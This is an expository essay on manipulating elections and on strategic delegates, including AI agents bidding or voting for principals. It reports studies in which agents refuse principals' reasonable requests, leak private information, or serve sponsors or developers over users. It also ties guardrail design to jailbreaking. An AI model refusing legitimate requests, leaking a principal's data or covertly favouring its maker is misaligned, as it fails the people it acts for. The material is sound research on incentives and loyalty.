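The Borda election with three voters shows how a strategic delegate can remove its own voter's reason to lie but give another voter one. Voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c, d, and voters 2 and 3 rank them b, a, c, d. Suppose voter 1's delegate sees the other ballots and finds the best reply, while the other two delegates copy whatever ranking they receive. Voter 1 can safely be honest, because her delegate moves b to the bottom and a wins. But voter 2 can now gain by telling his delegate b, c, d, a. Then a can get at most 5 points, while b already has 6 from voters 2 and 3. Voter 1's delegate can no longer make a win, so its best reply elects b.

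Giving everyone a delegate that votes strategically seems fair. Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron proposed such a system in 1996. *Declared-Strategy Voting*, Cranor's short account of the idea, describes the choice that Ross Perot's supporters faced in the 1992 US presidential election. They could vote for him and waste their votes, or vote for their second choice and hide what they really wanted. Under declared-strategy voting, they would tell a computer how much they liked each candidate, and it would work out the most effective ballot for them. In one version, the software keeps revising everyone's ballots until no voter could do better with a different ballot.

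A principal can still gain by lying to a delegate that votes strategically on its behalf. Take a plurality election in which ties go to a before b and b before c. Voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, c, a; and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Each delegate starts by voting for its principal's reported favourite. The delegates then take turns, each changing its vote if that gets its principal a better result.

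| What voter 1 tells her delegate | First votes | Votes after revision | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (the truth) | a, b, c | a, c, c | c, her last choice |
| b, a, c | b, b, c | b, b, c | b, her second choice |

If voter 1 is honest, the three-way tie goes to a. Voter 2 likes a least, so his delegate switches to c, which then has two votes, and voter 1's delegate can't change the result. If she claims to like b best, b has two votes from the start and remains the winner. When she is honest, her delegate chooses the best vote at each step given how the others are voting, but it can't take into account how they will react.

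For some kinds of decision, declared-strategy voting does remove the incentive to lie to your delegate. LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, consider three players who must agree on a number between 0% and 100%, and whose ideals are 25%, 40% and 70%. If the result is the average of their votes, honest votes give 45%, and the third player can raise it to 55% by voting 100%. If the players tell software their true ideals and it votes strategically for all three, it settles on votes of 0%, 20% and 100%, which average 40%. The first player wants a lower result, but telling the software that his ideal is 0% changes nothing, since it already votes 0% for him.

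LeGrand and colleagues report a proof that nobody can gain by misleading this system, provided every player prefers results closer to their ideal. Such preferences are single-peaked, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, and the delegates have turned the average into a relative of the median rule. With three players, the result is always the median of their three ideals and the fixed points 1/3 and 2/3. The organisers could have used that rule directly, without delegates.

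### Honest in equilibrium

The revelation principle and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem are compatible because they involve different standards of honesty. The theorem is about strategy-proof rules, under which honesty is *dominant*, meaning it's best whatever the others report. The revelation principle only makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning it's best if the others are honest too, given what each person believes about the others' preferences.

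The difference matters in Myerson's example. He looks for a plan that makes honesty an equilibrium and lets the buyer and seller trade as often as possible while treating them alike. A seller with a value of $0 or a buyer with a value of $100 is *eager*. If both report being eager, they trade at $50. If only one does, they trade with probability 5/6, at $20 if the seller reported being eager and $80 if the buyer did. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether or not he is honest, so he gains nothing by lying.

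But if his delegate has studied the buyer and puts the chance that she is eager at 80% instead of 50%, honesty is worth $43.33 to him and lying about being eager is worth $53.33. If he learns that she has already told the mediator she is eager, honesty is worth $50 and lying $66.67. Myerson notes that the plan depends on both people speaking to the mediator separately. A provider whose delegates serve both sides would have to keep the delegates from sharing what they learn.

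### Lying to an agent that learns

Delegates that act repeatedly can learn from experience, and advertisers have used such software for years to bid for space on web pages. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied what users should tell these agents. Each user enters a value for an item once, and the agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for the same kind of item.

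An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by making the best fixed bid in every auction, with the others' bids unchanged. The agents in the study use algorithms that drive their average regret towards zero. One standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, starts by giving every possible bid the same weight. After each auction it shifts weight towards bids that would have done well, and it picks each new bid at random according to the weights. The agents never bid above the value their user declared.

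In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It's the classic strategy-proof design for people who bid directly in a single auction. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated it with two agents, whose users declared values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. After that, the second agent lost whatever it bid, so no bid did better than another, and its bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner paid about 0.27 on average.

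A user whose true value is 0.4, facing a rival at 0.5, always loses if she is honest with her agent. If she declares a value of 1 instead, she always wins and pays about 0.27 for something worth 0.4 to her.

The opposite holds in first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid. People who bid directly have an obvious reason to bid less than their true value, but a learning agent does this for them. The agent with the higher declared value lowers its bids until the other agent starts winning, and ends up paying roughly the lower declared value. If the user with the value of 0.4 declared 1, she would win but pay about 0.5, which is a loss. So users do best to tell these agents the truth, although the auction itself isn't strategy-proof.

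The proof for first-price auctions covers two agents that rarely choose bids with a clearly worse record, and it assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that this assumption is unnecessary for agents that use multiplicative weights. The result for second-price auctions also depends on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which all the agents bid at random for a long time before they start to learn, and those agents end up bidding their users' values. A user would therefore have to know this technical detail of the training to know whether she should lie.

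*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, a companion paper by the same two researchers (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), treats the users' choice of what to declare as a game of its own. In one example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each firm tells its agent its costs, and the agents learn how much to produce.

| Costs declared by firms 1 and 2 | Quantities | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
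|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Firm 1 makes its own agent produce too much by understating its costs. This would hurt firm 1 if firm 2's production stayed the same, but firm 2's agent responds by cutting back. Voter 1's lie in the plurality election worked the same way. When both firms understate their costs, both end up worse off in equilibrium than if they had been honest.

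Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that a user can have a reason to lie to her agent even if she has a dominant strategy in the underlying game. She has one when she would do better by publicly committing to some other strategy and letting the other player respond, because lying to her agent is a way of making that commitment. So a strategy-proof rule doesn't guarantee that users will be honest with delegates that learn over many rounds. After a single vote, the other delegates have no later round in which to react, but many committees and boards vote every month.

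Lies can also hurt the people who run the procedure. In a first-price auction for two advertising slots, with two users who value a click equally, Kolumbus and Nisan find an equilibrium in which one user declares as high a value as possible and the other declares about 54% of their true value. The users then keep 89% of the total value, and the auctioneer gets 11% instead of the 31% it would get if both were honest. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

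### What the delegate can reach

Dube's paper gives a general answer to the question of when honesty pays. A principal can only influence the outcome through the messages that her delegate would send in response to something she might tell it. Dube calls this set of messages the delegate's *reach*. If $\pi_i(t)$ is the message that the delegate of principal $i$ sends after hearing the report $t$, then

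$$\text{Reach}_i = \{\pi_i(t) : t \text{ is a possible report}\}.$$

Let $U_i(m \mid \theta_i)$ be the expected utility of a principal with true preferences $\theta_i$ if her delegate sends the message $m$ and the other principals are honest with their delegates. The delegate's *within-range regret* is

$$W_i(\theta_i) = \max_{m \in \text{Reach}_i} U_i(m \mid \theta_i) - U_i(\pi_i(\theta_i) \mid \theta_i).$$

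Dube's first theorem is that the most a person can gain by lying to her delegate equals $W_i(\theta_i)$, which is how much better she could do with the best message in the delegate's reach than with the one it sends when she reports honestly. The proof is that choosing what to tell the delegate amounts to choosing a message from its reach, so her best report gets her the best reachable message. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when the delegate sends that message in response to the truth, that is, when it is loyal.

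In the Borda election, suppose voter 1 values a win for a at 1 and a win for b at 0.6. A delegate that copies her ranking can submit any of the 24 possible ballots. Her honest ranking elects b and a lie elects a, so the within-range regret is 0.4. Now suppose the delegate asks only for her favourite and lists the other options alphabetically. It can submit only four ballots, and b wins with all of them, so the within-range regret is zero. She has no reason to lie to this delegate, but only because it is too crude to submit a ballot that elects a.

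Dube therefore separates within-range regret from ordinary regret, which compares the delegate's message with every message the rules allow. A delegate that always sends the same message has no within-range regret but may have high ordinary regret. Within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58% of 60,000 randomly generated games, and averaged 1.17 compared with 1.64 for ordinary regret.

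A first-price auction shows how to calculate the gain from lying. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at $v$, her delegate bids whatever value she reports, and the highest competing bid is at most $b$ with probability $F(b)$. A bid of $b$ earns her $(v-b)F(b)$ on average. If she is honest, the delegate bids $v$ and she earns nothing even when she wins. Her best report is some lower value $b^*$, so

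$$W_i(v) = (v-b^*)F(b^*).$$

If $v$ is 200 and the competing bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300, her best report is 100. She then has a one-in-three chance of a profit of 100, so lying gains her about 33 on average. In a second-price auction with the same delegate, she would have no reason to lie. Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse because their delegates learn how to bid, while this one bids whatever value she reports. Whether she benefits from reporting truthfully therefore depends on both the delegate and the auction rules.

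The identity between the gain and the regret is nearly true by definition, and Dube presents it as generalising the reversal that Kolumbus and Nisan discovered. It still helps readers avoid confusing two kinds of regret. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents have almost no regret in the usual sense, which treats the other agents' bids as fixed, but they can have plenty of within-range regret, because a different declaration would have changed those bids.

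### What guardrails do to honesty

Providers limit what their delegates may do, for example by giving a bidding agent a maximum bid or a language model safety training. Dube proves that no such *guardrail* can have all of the following properties for a principal who has a single best reachable message.

- It is *binding*: if she is honest, the delegate sends something other than that best message.
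- It is *truthful*: she can't gain by lying to the delegate.
- It is *capability-preserving*: she can still get the delegate to send the best message by reporting something or other.

To see why, suppose a guardrail is truthful and capability-preserving. The best message is still available to her, and honesty gets her the best available message. So honesty gets her that message, and the guardrail isn't binding.

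The result implies that providers who stop delegates from misreporting their principals' preferences can give principals a reason to lie to their delegates. Suppose voter 1's delegate looks for the best ballot for her, but a filter replaces any ballot that buries her reported second choice with the ranking she reported. If she honestly reports a, b, c, d, her delegate tries to submit a, c, d, b, the filter replaces it, and b wins. If she instead tells her delegate that her ranking is a, c, d, b, the delegate submits that ranking, the filter allows it, and a wins.

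*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a training method that treats truthfulness as a fixed boundary of this kind. Its agents learn to withhold information that could help an opponent, but the training never rewards them for misrepresenting anything. This policy may be sensible for negotiations. In an election where every voter must submit a full ranking, however, an agent cannot withhold any of it, and the boundary would leave voter 1 with the same temptation.

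Dube shows that whether honesty is optimal can depend on where a provider restricts the delegate. If the provider fixes a set of allowed messages and lets the delegate choose the best of them, honesty remains optimal, because the delegate still makes the best available choice for whatever preferences it is given. However, the principal loses the best message if it isn't in the set. If the provider instead lets the delegate choose freely and alters its choice afterwards, people can gain by phrasing their requests to account for the alteration, provided the best message is still in reach. Dube suggests that prompt engineering and jailbreaking, the practice of wording requests to get around a model's safety training, have the same cause.

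Burying doesn't fit the first method well. Whether the ballot a, c, d, b buries b depends on what the voter really thinks of b, so a provider can't list the forbidden ballots in advance. It has to rely on what she says about herself, which she can change.

A guardrail that binds has to cost something, and Dube puts a lower limit on the total. If every message far enough from the best one loses at least $\delta$, and the guardrail pushes the honest message that far away, then

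$$\kappa + W_i \geq \delta,$$

where $\kappa$ is the value that the guardrail puts permanently out of reach. Designers can choose whether principals pay through lost options or through the need to lie, but they can't avoid both.

### A test on 25 language models

In July 2026 Dube tested the theory on 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one competitor, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The client's true value was between 100 and 300. Dube instructed each model to maximise the client's expected profit, then applied an undisclosed cap that left bids up to 40 unchanged and counted only 40% of any amount above 40. Dube repeated this for 25 reported values, from 50 to 650, to find which report would have served the client best.

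For a client with a value of 200, the best bid is 100. Most models bid half the value reported to them, so an honest report produced a bid of 100, which the cap cut to 64, for an expected profit of about 29.0. If the client had claimed a value of 375, these models would have bid 188, the cap would have cut the bid to about 99, and the expected profit would have been about 33.3.

With every model, the client could have gained by exaggerating. Averaged over the client's possible values, within-range regret was between 2.2 and 5.8, and the best report was between 1.2 and 1.8 times the truth. Without a cap, the best bids would have earned 37.5 on average, so the largest regret is about 15% of that. The lowest figures came from small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but these models bid less accurately and didn't serve their clients better.

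When Dube replaced the soft cap with a hard one that cut every bid above 40 to 40, within-range regret fell to zero on all 25 models. Exaggerating was pointless because it could not get a higher bid through. The clients lost 16.2 on average compared with the best bids.

Dube also gave five of the models two other versions of the task. In one, the model chose from a menu of bids equal to a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reported value. In the other, Dube told the model the formula for the cap, and the model had to allow for it. The table gives the within-range regret in each case.

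| Model | Cap applied afterwards | Choice from a menu | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.39 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 0.00 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 0.00 | 8.98 |

The menu made honesty optimal for four of the five models, but it always included half the reported value, which is the best bid even without a cap. It therefore didn't really restrict honest clients, and we can learn little from the zeros about menus that leave out the best bid. The last column is more informative. Three models tried to correct for the cap but got the arithmetic wrong, so their clients had more to gain from lying than if the models had known nothing about the cap.

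The design has other limits, many of which Dube acknowledges. Dube imposed the cap, which was unrelated to the models' safety training. Seventeen of the 25 models bid identically, and once a model bids half the reported value, the formula for the cap determines the regret. Their agreement therefore confirms that they can solve a textbook auction problem, but adds little to the theorem. Nobody played the client, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice that they gain by exaggerating. It also involved a single bidder facing a known range of bids, whereas a voter's gain from lying depends on ballots she has to predict.

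### Saying less instead of lying

People who would never lie to a delegate may still tell it very little. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the group's decision is the average of two delegates' positions. Each principal weighs the burden of revealing more to her delegate against a penalty equal to the squared distance between her own position and that decision.

Suppose Alice and Bob both want a result 3 units above the delegates' starting assumption about what people want. Each hopes the other will do the explaining. With the cost function from the simulations, both reveal two thirds of the available information in equilibrium, and the group's decision is only 2 units above the starting assumption, 1 unit short of what they both want.

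If Bob instead wants a result 3 units below the starting assumption, each has to counter the other's influence. Both reveal about 89%, and the decision is 0. They would have reached the same result by meeting in person, so the delegates do no harm in this case.

Someone with moderate views can benefit from other people's badly informed delegates. Suppose Alice wants 3 and Bob wants 1. Alice reveals about 81% and Bob reveals nothing. The decision is about 1.2, which suits Bob much better than the 2 they would have settled on in person. Chen and colleagues prove that the group's combined penalty is never lower with delegates than with direct participation, so delegates can be better overall only because they save time. When Alice and Bob both want 3, delegates are worth using only if the burden of taking part in person is more than about 2.1 for each of them, measured in the same units as the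 penalty.

If the model allowed lying, the principal at 80 whose delegate speaks as if the principal were at 65 could correct the error by claiming to be at 110, provided the scale goes that far. Exaggerating would help an honest principal with a poorly informed delegate, much as it helps a client whose bids are capped.

### Knowing whether a delegate is loyal

A principal does best by telling a loyal delegate the truth, so she needs to know whether hers is loyal. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that long-term users of an assistant cannot reliably tell whether its answers serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged, because each answer can look helpful on its own.

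Even if principals could measure within-range regret, it wouldn't settle whether telling the delegate the truth pays, because a provider can reduce that regret to zero by limiting what the delegate can say. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine a subtle way of doing this. A shopping assistant asks mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully, and the recommending system follows those answers faithfully without knowing who the sponsor is. It can still recommend the wrong product, because nobody asked about the feature that mattered most to the user. A voting delegate could do the same by asking its principal about taxes and never about schools, and the logged answers would still be honest and the ballot would match them.

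Researchers can test some kinds of loyalty directly. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) had 13 models act for a principal while talking to someone with opposing interests, such as a buyer trying to find out a car seller's lowest price. Nine models failed their principals in at most 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing their principals' reasonable requests. Those of the nine that Li and Shi could score again on new test items leaked private information in 18% of runs. Such leaks matter in elections too, since a voter who learns the other rankings knows which candidate to bury. But the pressure in these tests came from the other party in the conversation, so the results can't show whether a model would favour the company that built it.

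Users who suspect a conflict of interest can word their requests to counter it, as tests in *Just Ask for a Table* showed for sponsored products, but this may not keep working. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) studies data sources whose interests differ from their users' and notes that such a source may try to infer what the user originally wanted and act on that instead. Users would then have to disguise their requests better, and honest users would be worse off because others disguise theirs.

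Dube advises telling a delegate only what it needs to find the best message, since extra information gives a disloyal delegate more to exploit. This is hard for a voter who doesn't know which facts about her will matter. Kolumbus and Nisan expect competition to help, because another company could offer a better agent if a platform's own agent serves advertisers badly. But advertisers can compare their profits, while a voter sees only one result and would need to know how the election would have gone with a different delegate to make a similar comparison.

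She can find that out if the organisers publish the ballots. With four options, she or anyone she trusts can try all 24 rankings against the other ballots and see whether any would have elected an option she prefers to the winner. If a delegate repeatedly misses such chances, she has grounds to replace it. A single miss proves little, because the delegate voted before seeing the other ballots, and she can't tell a wrong guess about them from a favour to the provider. Publishing the ballots also gives every delegate better data for predicting the next election.

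## Computational hardness as a defence against manipulation

With four options, a delegate can try all 24 ballots before a vote. With 20 options there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ballots, and testing them all at a million a second would take 77,000 years. So a profitable lie can exist without anyone being able to find it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using this difficulty as a defence. If every acceptable rule sometimes rewards lying, we can at least choose one that makes profitable lies too hard to find, and voters may then report honestly because they can't find a better ballot. They wanted voting procedures to be "easy to use but hard to abuse", as a good code is easy for the intended reader to decipher and hard for everyone else.

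The manipulation problem is to determine whether a voter who knows all the other ballots can cast one that makes the option she wants win. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a large family of famous problems, none of which has a known efficient method that works in every case.

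Real voters never know all the other ballots, but Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that a manipulator does, because a defence should hold up under the conditions that suit the manipulator best.

### A quick way to find the right ballot

Many common rules fail this test badly, because a short procedure finds the right ballot whenever there is one.

1. Put the option you want to elect at the top.
2. For the next place, look for a remaining option that you can put there without stopping yours from winning.
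3. If you find one, put it there and go on to the next place. If you don't, give up, because no ballot will work.

Computer scientists call such a procedure *greedy* because it fills each place without looking ahead. Procaccia (2021), in *Strategic Manipulation*, runs it on the Borda election with three voters. Voter 1 wants a to win, and the other two rank the options b, a, c, d, which gives b 6 points, a 4, c 2 and d 0.

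| Place on voter 1's ballot | Option tried | Its total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3 points) | a | 7 | placed |
| Second (2 points) | b | 8 | rejected, since b would win |
| Second (2 points) | c | 4 | placed |
| Third (1 point) | b | 7 | rejected, since b would tie with a |
| Third (1 point) | d | 1 | placed |
| Fourth (0 points) | b | 6 | placed |

The resulting ballot, a, c, d, b, buries b and elects a by 7 points to 6. With $m$ options, the procedure needs at most $m(m-1)/2$ checks after filling first place, or 190 for 20 options. A voter can find the best result she can get by running the procedure for her favourite, then for her second choice, and so on until it succeeds.

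Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the procedure works for any rule that meets two conditions. The rule must give each option a score and elect the one with the highest, and an option's score must never fall when a voter moves more options below it without moving any above it.

To prove this, suppose the procedure gets stuck although some ballot Q would elect a. Let u be the unplaced option that Q ranks highest. Put u in the next free place and the other unplaced options below it. Every option now below u is also below u on Q, so u scores no more than it does with Q. Option a is at the top, so it scores at least as much as it does with Q. Since a beats u with Q, it also beats u here, so the procedure could have placed u and was not stuck.

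Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet the conditions. So does maximin, which scores each option by its worst result in a head-to-head vote against another option. Combining such rules doesn't make manipulation hard. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score, which the same procedure can still manipulate.

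Under Borda, a manipulator needs only the totals, such as the four in the example, and not the other ballots. A good opinion poll could approximate them.

### Rules that resist

Chess federations often break ties between players by adding up the scores of the opponents each has beaten. Bartholdi and colleagues applied the same idea to Copeland voting, breaking ties between the options with the most head-to-head wins by adding up the scores of the rivals each beat. They proved that a voter's manipulation problem under this rule, *second-order Copeland*, is NP-hard. The greedy procedure fails because the order of the options further down a ballot now matters. Ranking c above d can raise c's score, which raises the tie-break total of every option that beat c.

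Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as an election. The puzzle has a set of statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition names three statements or their negations, at least one of which must be true. In the election, each statement and its negation are rival candidates. The other voters are evenly split between the two, so the manipulator's ballot decides which of them wins their head-to-head vote. Each condition is also a candidate, and will catch up with the manipulator's favourite unless the condition is met. She therefore has to solve the puzzle to elect her favourite. With 50 statements, she has $2^{50}$ ways to break the ties, or about a million billion.

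Unlike second-order Copeland, instant-runoff voting is widely used, including to elect Australia's House of Representatives. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a successful manipulation under this rule is also NP-hard for a single voter, and they thought it "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use today" in this respect. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* lists a few more such rules, including two that repeatedly eliminate the options with the lowest Borda scores.

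Instant-runoff is hard to manipulate because one ballot can change which option drops out, and that changes where other people's ballots go. In the lunch vote, wine drops out first and beer, the Dutchmen's last choice, wins. If one Dutchman puts wine first, each drink has three first places. Unless the tie-break removes wine, wine then wins by six votes to three. He gains by keeping wine in after the first round, and with more options there may be a similar chance in every round.

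*When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, gives an algorithm for manipulating elections in which options drop out round by round. The algorithm simulates the count, and branches only when the manipulator's vote could save the option about to drop out. It then explores both saving that option and letting it drop out. A vote that saves an option stays with it until that option drops out, so the manipulator has no choices to make in the meantime. This keeps the search small, because each extra option multiplies the work by at most about 1.62, whereas adding a twentieth option multiplies the number of possible rankings by 20.

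| Options | Possible ballots | Greedy procedure: most checks | Instant-runoff search: growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 45 | 123 |
| 20 | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 190 | 15,127 |

The running time of the instant-runoff search is roughly proportional to 1.62 to the power of the number of options, multiplied by the combined number of options and voters. With 20 options and 1,000 voters, that is about 15 million simple steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a minute. The problem is still NP-hard, and the search time eventually outgrows any polynomial as options are added, but this makes no practical difference in an election of ordinary size.

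### Few options and unequal votes

If the number of options is small and fixed, a single voter can find their best ballot by trying every one, under any rule whose votes can be counted efficiently. With three options, there are only six possible rankings. Even a group of 100 voters acting together can try every combination, because only the number of them casting each ballot matters. There are about 97 million combinations, too many for a person to check but manageable for a computer.

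Conitzer and colleagues showed that the difficulty of manipulation changes when some voters have more votes than others, as at a shareholders' meeting. Suppose shareholders choose among proposals a, b and c by the *veto rule*, under which each casts all their votes against one proposal and the proposal with the fewest votes against it wins. So far a has 15 votes against it, and b and c have none. Five allies who want a to win hold 10, 8, 6, 4 and 4 votes. They need at least 16 votes against b and 16 against c, and since they have 32 in total, they must split them exactly in half. They can, because 10 + 6 and 8 + 4 + 4 both make 16. Three allies with 12, 12 and 8 votes have the same total but can't split it evenly, so b or c wins.

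Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum is NP-hard. Conitzer and colleagues used hardness results of this kind to find how many options each voting rule needs before manipulation becomes NP-hard for a group whose votes have unequal weights.

| Rule | Making an option win is NP-hard from | Making an option lose is NP-hard from |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 3 options | 3 options |
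| Borda, veto | 3 options | never |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 options | never |
| Plurality | never | never |

For most of these rules, then, hardness only protects against groups trying to make a particular option win. A group that wants to stop an option from winning can efficiently work out how to do so under every rule in the table except instant-runoff.

I doubt that the hardness of splitting votes would hinder many shareholders. Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that the splitting problem is easy when the numbers are small, and that it has good approximate solutions even when they are large. Allied shareholders would struggle only if their holdings were very large and they needed an almost perfect split.

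### Hard cases may be rare

If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists assume, an NP-hardness proof shows that any efficient method for finding a manipulation must fail on some elections. Those elections may look nothing like real ones. The proof for second-order Copeland, for example, needs an electorate split exactly in half over many pairs of candidates. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged in 1989 that most real elections might be easy to manipulate and that good heuristics might exist, but noted that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it guarantees only that some profile is manipulable.

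Researchers next looked for a rule that is hard to manipulate in, say, 99% of cases. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, explained why nobody had found one. To use their attack, a manipulator only needs to be able to run the rule.

1. Cast any ballot and see who wins. Call the winner x.
2. For each other option y, try a ballot with y at the top and x at the bottom.
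3. Stop as soon as the winner changes.

In the Borda election, voter 1 could find her best false ballot in two counts. She first tries her honest ballot, which elects b, and then a ballot with a at the top and b at the bottom, which elects a.

The attack always works if the manipulator can elect exactly two of the options and the election is *weakly monotone*. This second condition means that, for any options x and y, if she can elect y at all, then ranking y first and x last doesn't elect x. So if 90% of the manipulable elections under some rule meet both conditions, the attack succeeds in at least 90% of them.

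Conitzer and Sandholm argue that sensible rules will usually have these two properties. Supporting an option ought to help it, and in a large electorate three options are much less likely than two to finish within a vote of each other. They tested this by generating 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting. In one set of tests, with three options and one manipulator, each voter ranked each pair of options "correctly" about 60% of the time. The share of elections with both properties approached 100% for every common rule as the number of voters grew. With completely random ballots, it approached 100% or at least exceeded 70%. Instant-runoff did worse than the other rules when there were five options, partly because they classed many doubtful elections as lacking the properties.

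Using a rule whose winner is hard to compute would not stop manipulation, because the organisers have to compute the winner somehow and a manipulator can use the same program. Another defence, which Conitzer and Sandholm consider, is to banish every voter whose ballot could have changed the result, so that those voters no longer care who won. This would remove all reason to lie, but they prove that it can require banishing more than half the electorate.

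Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a different approach from 2007, in which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein tried to define especially demanding ways to generate elections, called *junta distributions*. They hoped that a manipulation method that usually succeeds on these distributions would usually succeed on others. A greedy method did usually succeed on them for rules like Borda, but Procaccia and Rosenschein argued only informally that this success would carry over to other distributions, and other researchers have questioned how useful the idea is.

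### How often a random lie works

These results left open the possibility that some undiscovered rule makes manipulable profiles extremely rare. Later theorems have partly ruled this out. They all assume *impartial culture*, in which every voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random.

In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied voters whose preferences are random and who also pick their lies at random. They proved that if a rule is at least a distance $\varepsilon$ both from dictatorship and from having only two possible winners, the voters' chances of gaining from such a lie add up to at least $C\varepsilon^6$, where $C$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of voters. But with three options a voter can simply try all six ballots, so the theorem doesn't bear directly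 on computational hardness.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a result they first published in 2010, dealt with four or more options under rules that treat all options alike. In their theorem the lie is a small one. A random voter takes four neighbouring options on her ballot and shuffles them. With $n$ voters and $k$ options, this benefits her with probability at least

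$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^9\, n^4 k^{34}}.$$

Mossel and Rácz then removed the requirement that the rule treat options alike. Their $\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of profiles for which you would have to change the winner to turn the rule into one that nobody can ever manipulate. They proved that the probability that a random profile is manipulable is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67} k^{166}}.$$

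In a plurality vote with three voters and three options, where $a$ wins any three-way tie, there are 27 equally likely combinations of first choices. Changing the winner in 10 of them would make voter 1 a dictator, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 10/27, or about 0.37. The lower bound on the probability is therefore less than $10^{-156}$.

We can work out the true probability by hand. Nobody can gain if two voters share a first choice, because that option wins whatever the third voter does. The three first choices all differ in 6 of the 27 combinations, and then a wins. In these cases, a voter whose first choice is b or c gains by switching to the other if they rank a last. Each of these two voters ranks a last half the time, so at least one can gain in three quarters of these cases. The true probability is therefore $\frac{6}{27} \times \frac{3}{4}$, or one in six.

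For small electorates, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives a stronger bound than Mossel and Rácz's quantitative version. Ten voters and three options allow about 60 million profiles. If a rule isn't strategy-proof, at least one of these profiles is manipulable, so the probability that a uniformly random profile is manipulable is at least $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Mossel and Rácz's bound is about $6 \times 10^{-201}$. It exceeds the bound from counting profiles only at around 400 voters, when both are near $10^{-307}$.

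The theorem shows that no voting rule can stay well away from dictatorship while its manipulable profiles become exponentially rare, say by halving with each new voter. A polynomial bound shrinks more slowly than that in the long run, but this can require electorates far too large for the guarantee to have any practical value. For a committee of 12, simulation is a better way to find out how often lying helps a voter.

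Some decline in opportunities for manipulation is unavoidable as the number of voters, $n$, grows. Under plurality, a lone voter can change the result only if the leading options are tied or within a vote of each other. Friedgut and colleagues note that the share of profiles where this happens falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with a hundred times as many voters, there are about a tenth as many chances to manipulate.

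### When ballots aren't random

Voters' preferences are not uniformly random. If everyone prefers lower rents to higher ones, most of the profiles these theorems count will never occur. Friedgut and colleagues themselves give this as a reason not to abandon hardness as a defence. They also observe that no theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution of preferences, because for any rule there could be an electorate whose preferences always form a profile that nobody can manipulate. Even if manipulation is often easy for some voter, most voters may be unable to manipulate.

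The best reply so far comes from experiments. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh, 2010) reports on many millions of test elections under instant-runoff and the veto rule. The elections used random ballots, single-peaked preferences, real voting records, or an urn model. In the urn model, each ballot drawn goes back with extra copies, so later voters tend to resemble earlier ones. In almost every election, a program quickly found a manipulation or proved that there wasn't one. The exceptions under the veto rule were rather artificial elections with finely balanced results. Conitzer and Walsh add that the instant-runoff search often finished quickly even with hundreds of options.

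This evidence is a better answer to the objection about computation than to the one about opportunity. Walsh's experiments count an election as easy even when the program quickly proves that no lie would help, and in such an election honesty is safe. So the results show that computational hardness rarely protects a voting rule, but the number of voters and the closeness of the race still might.

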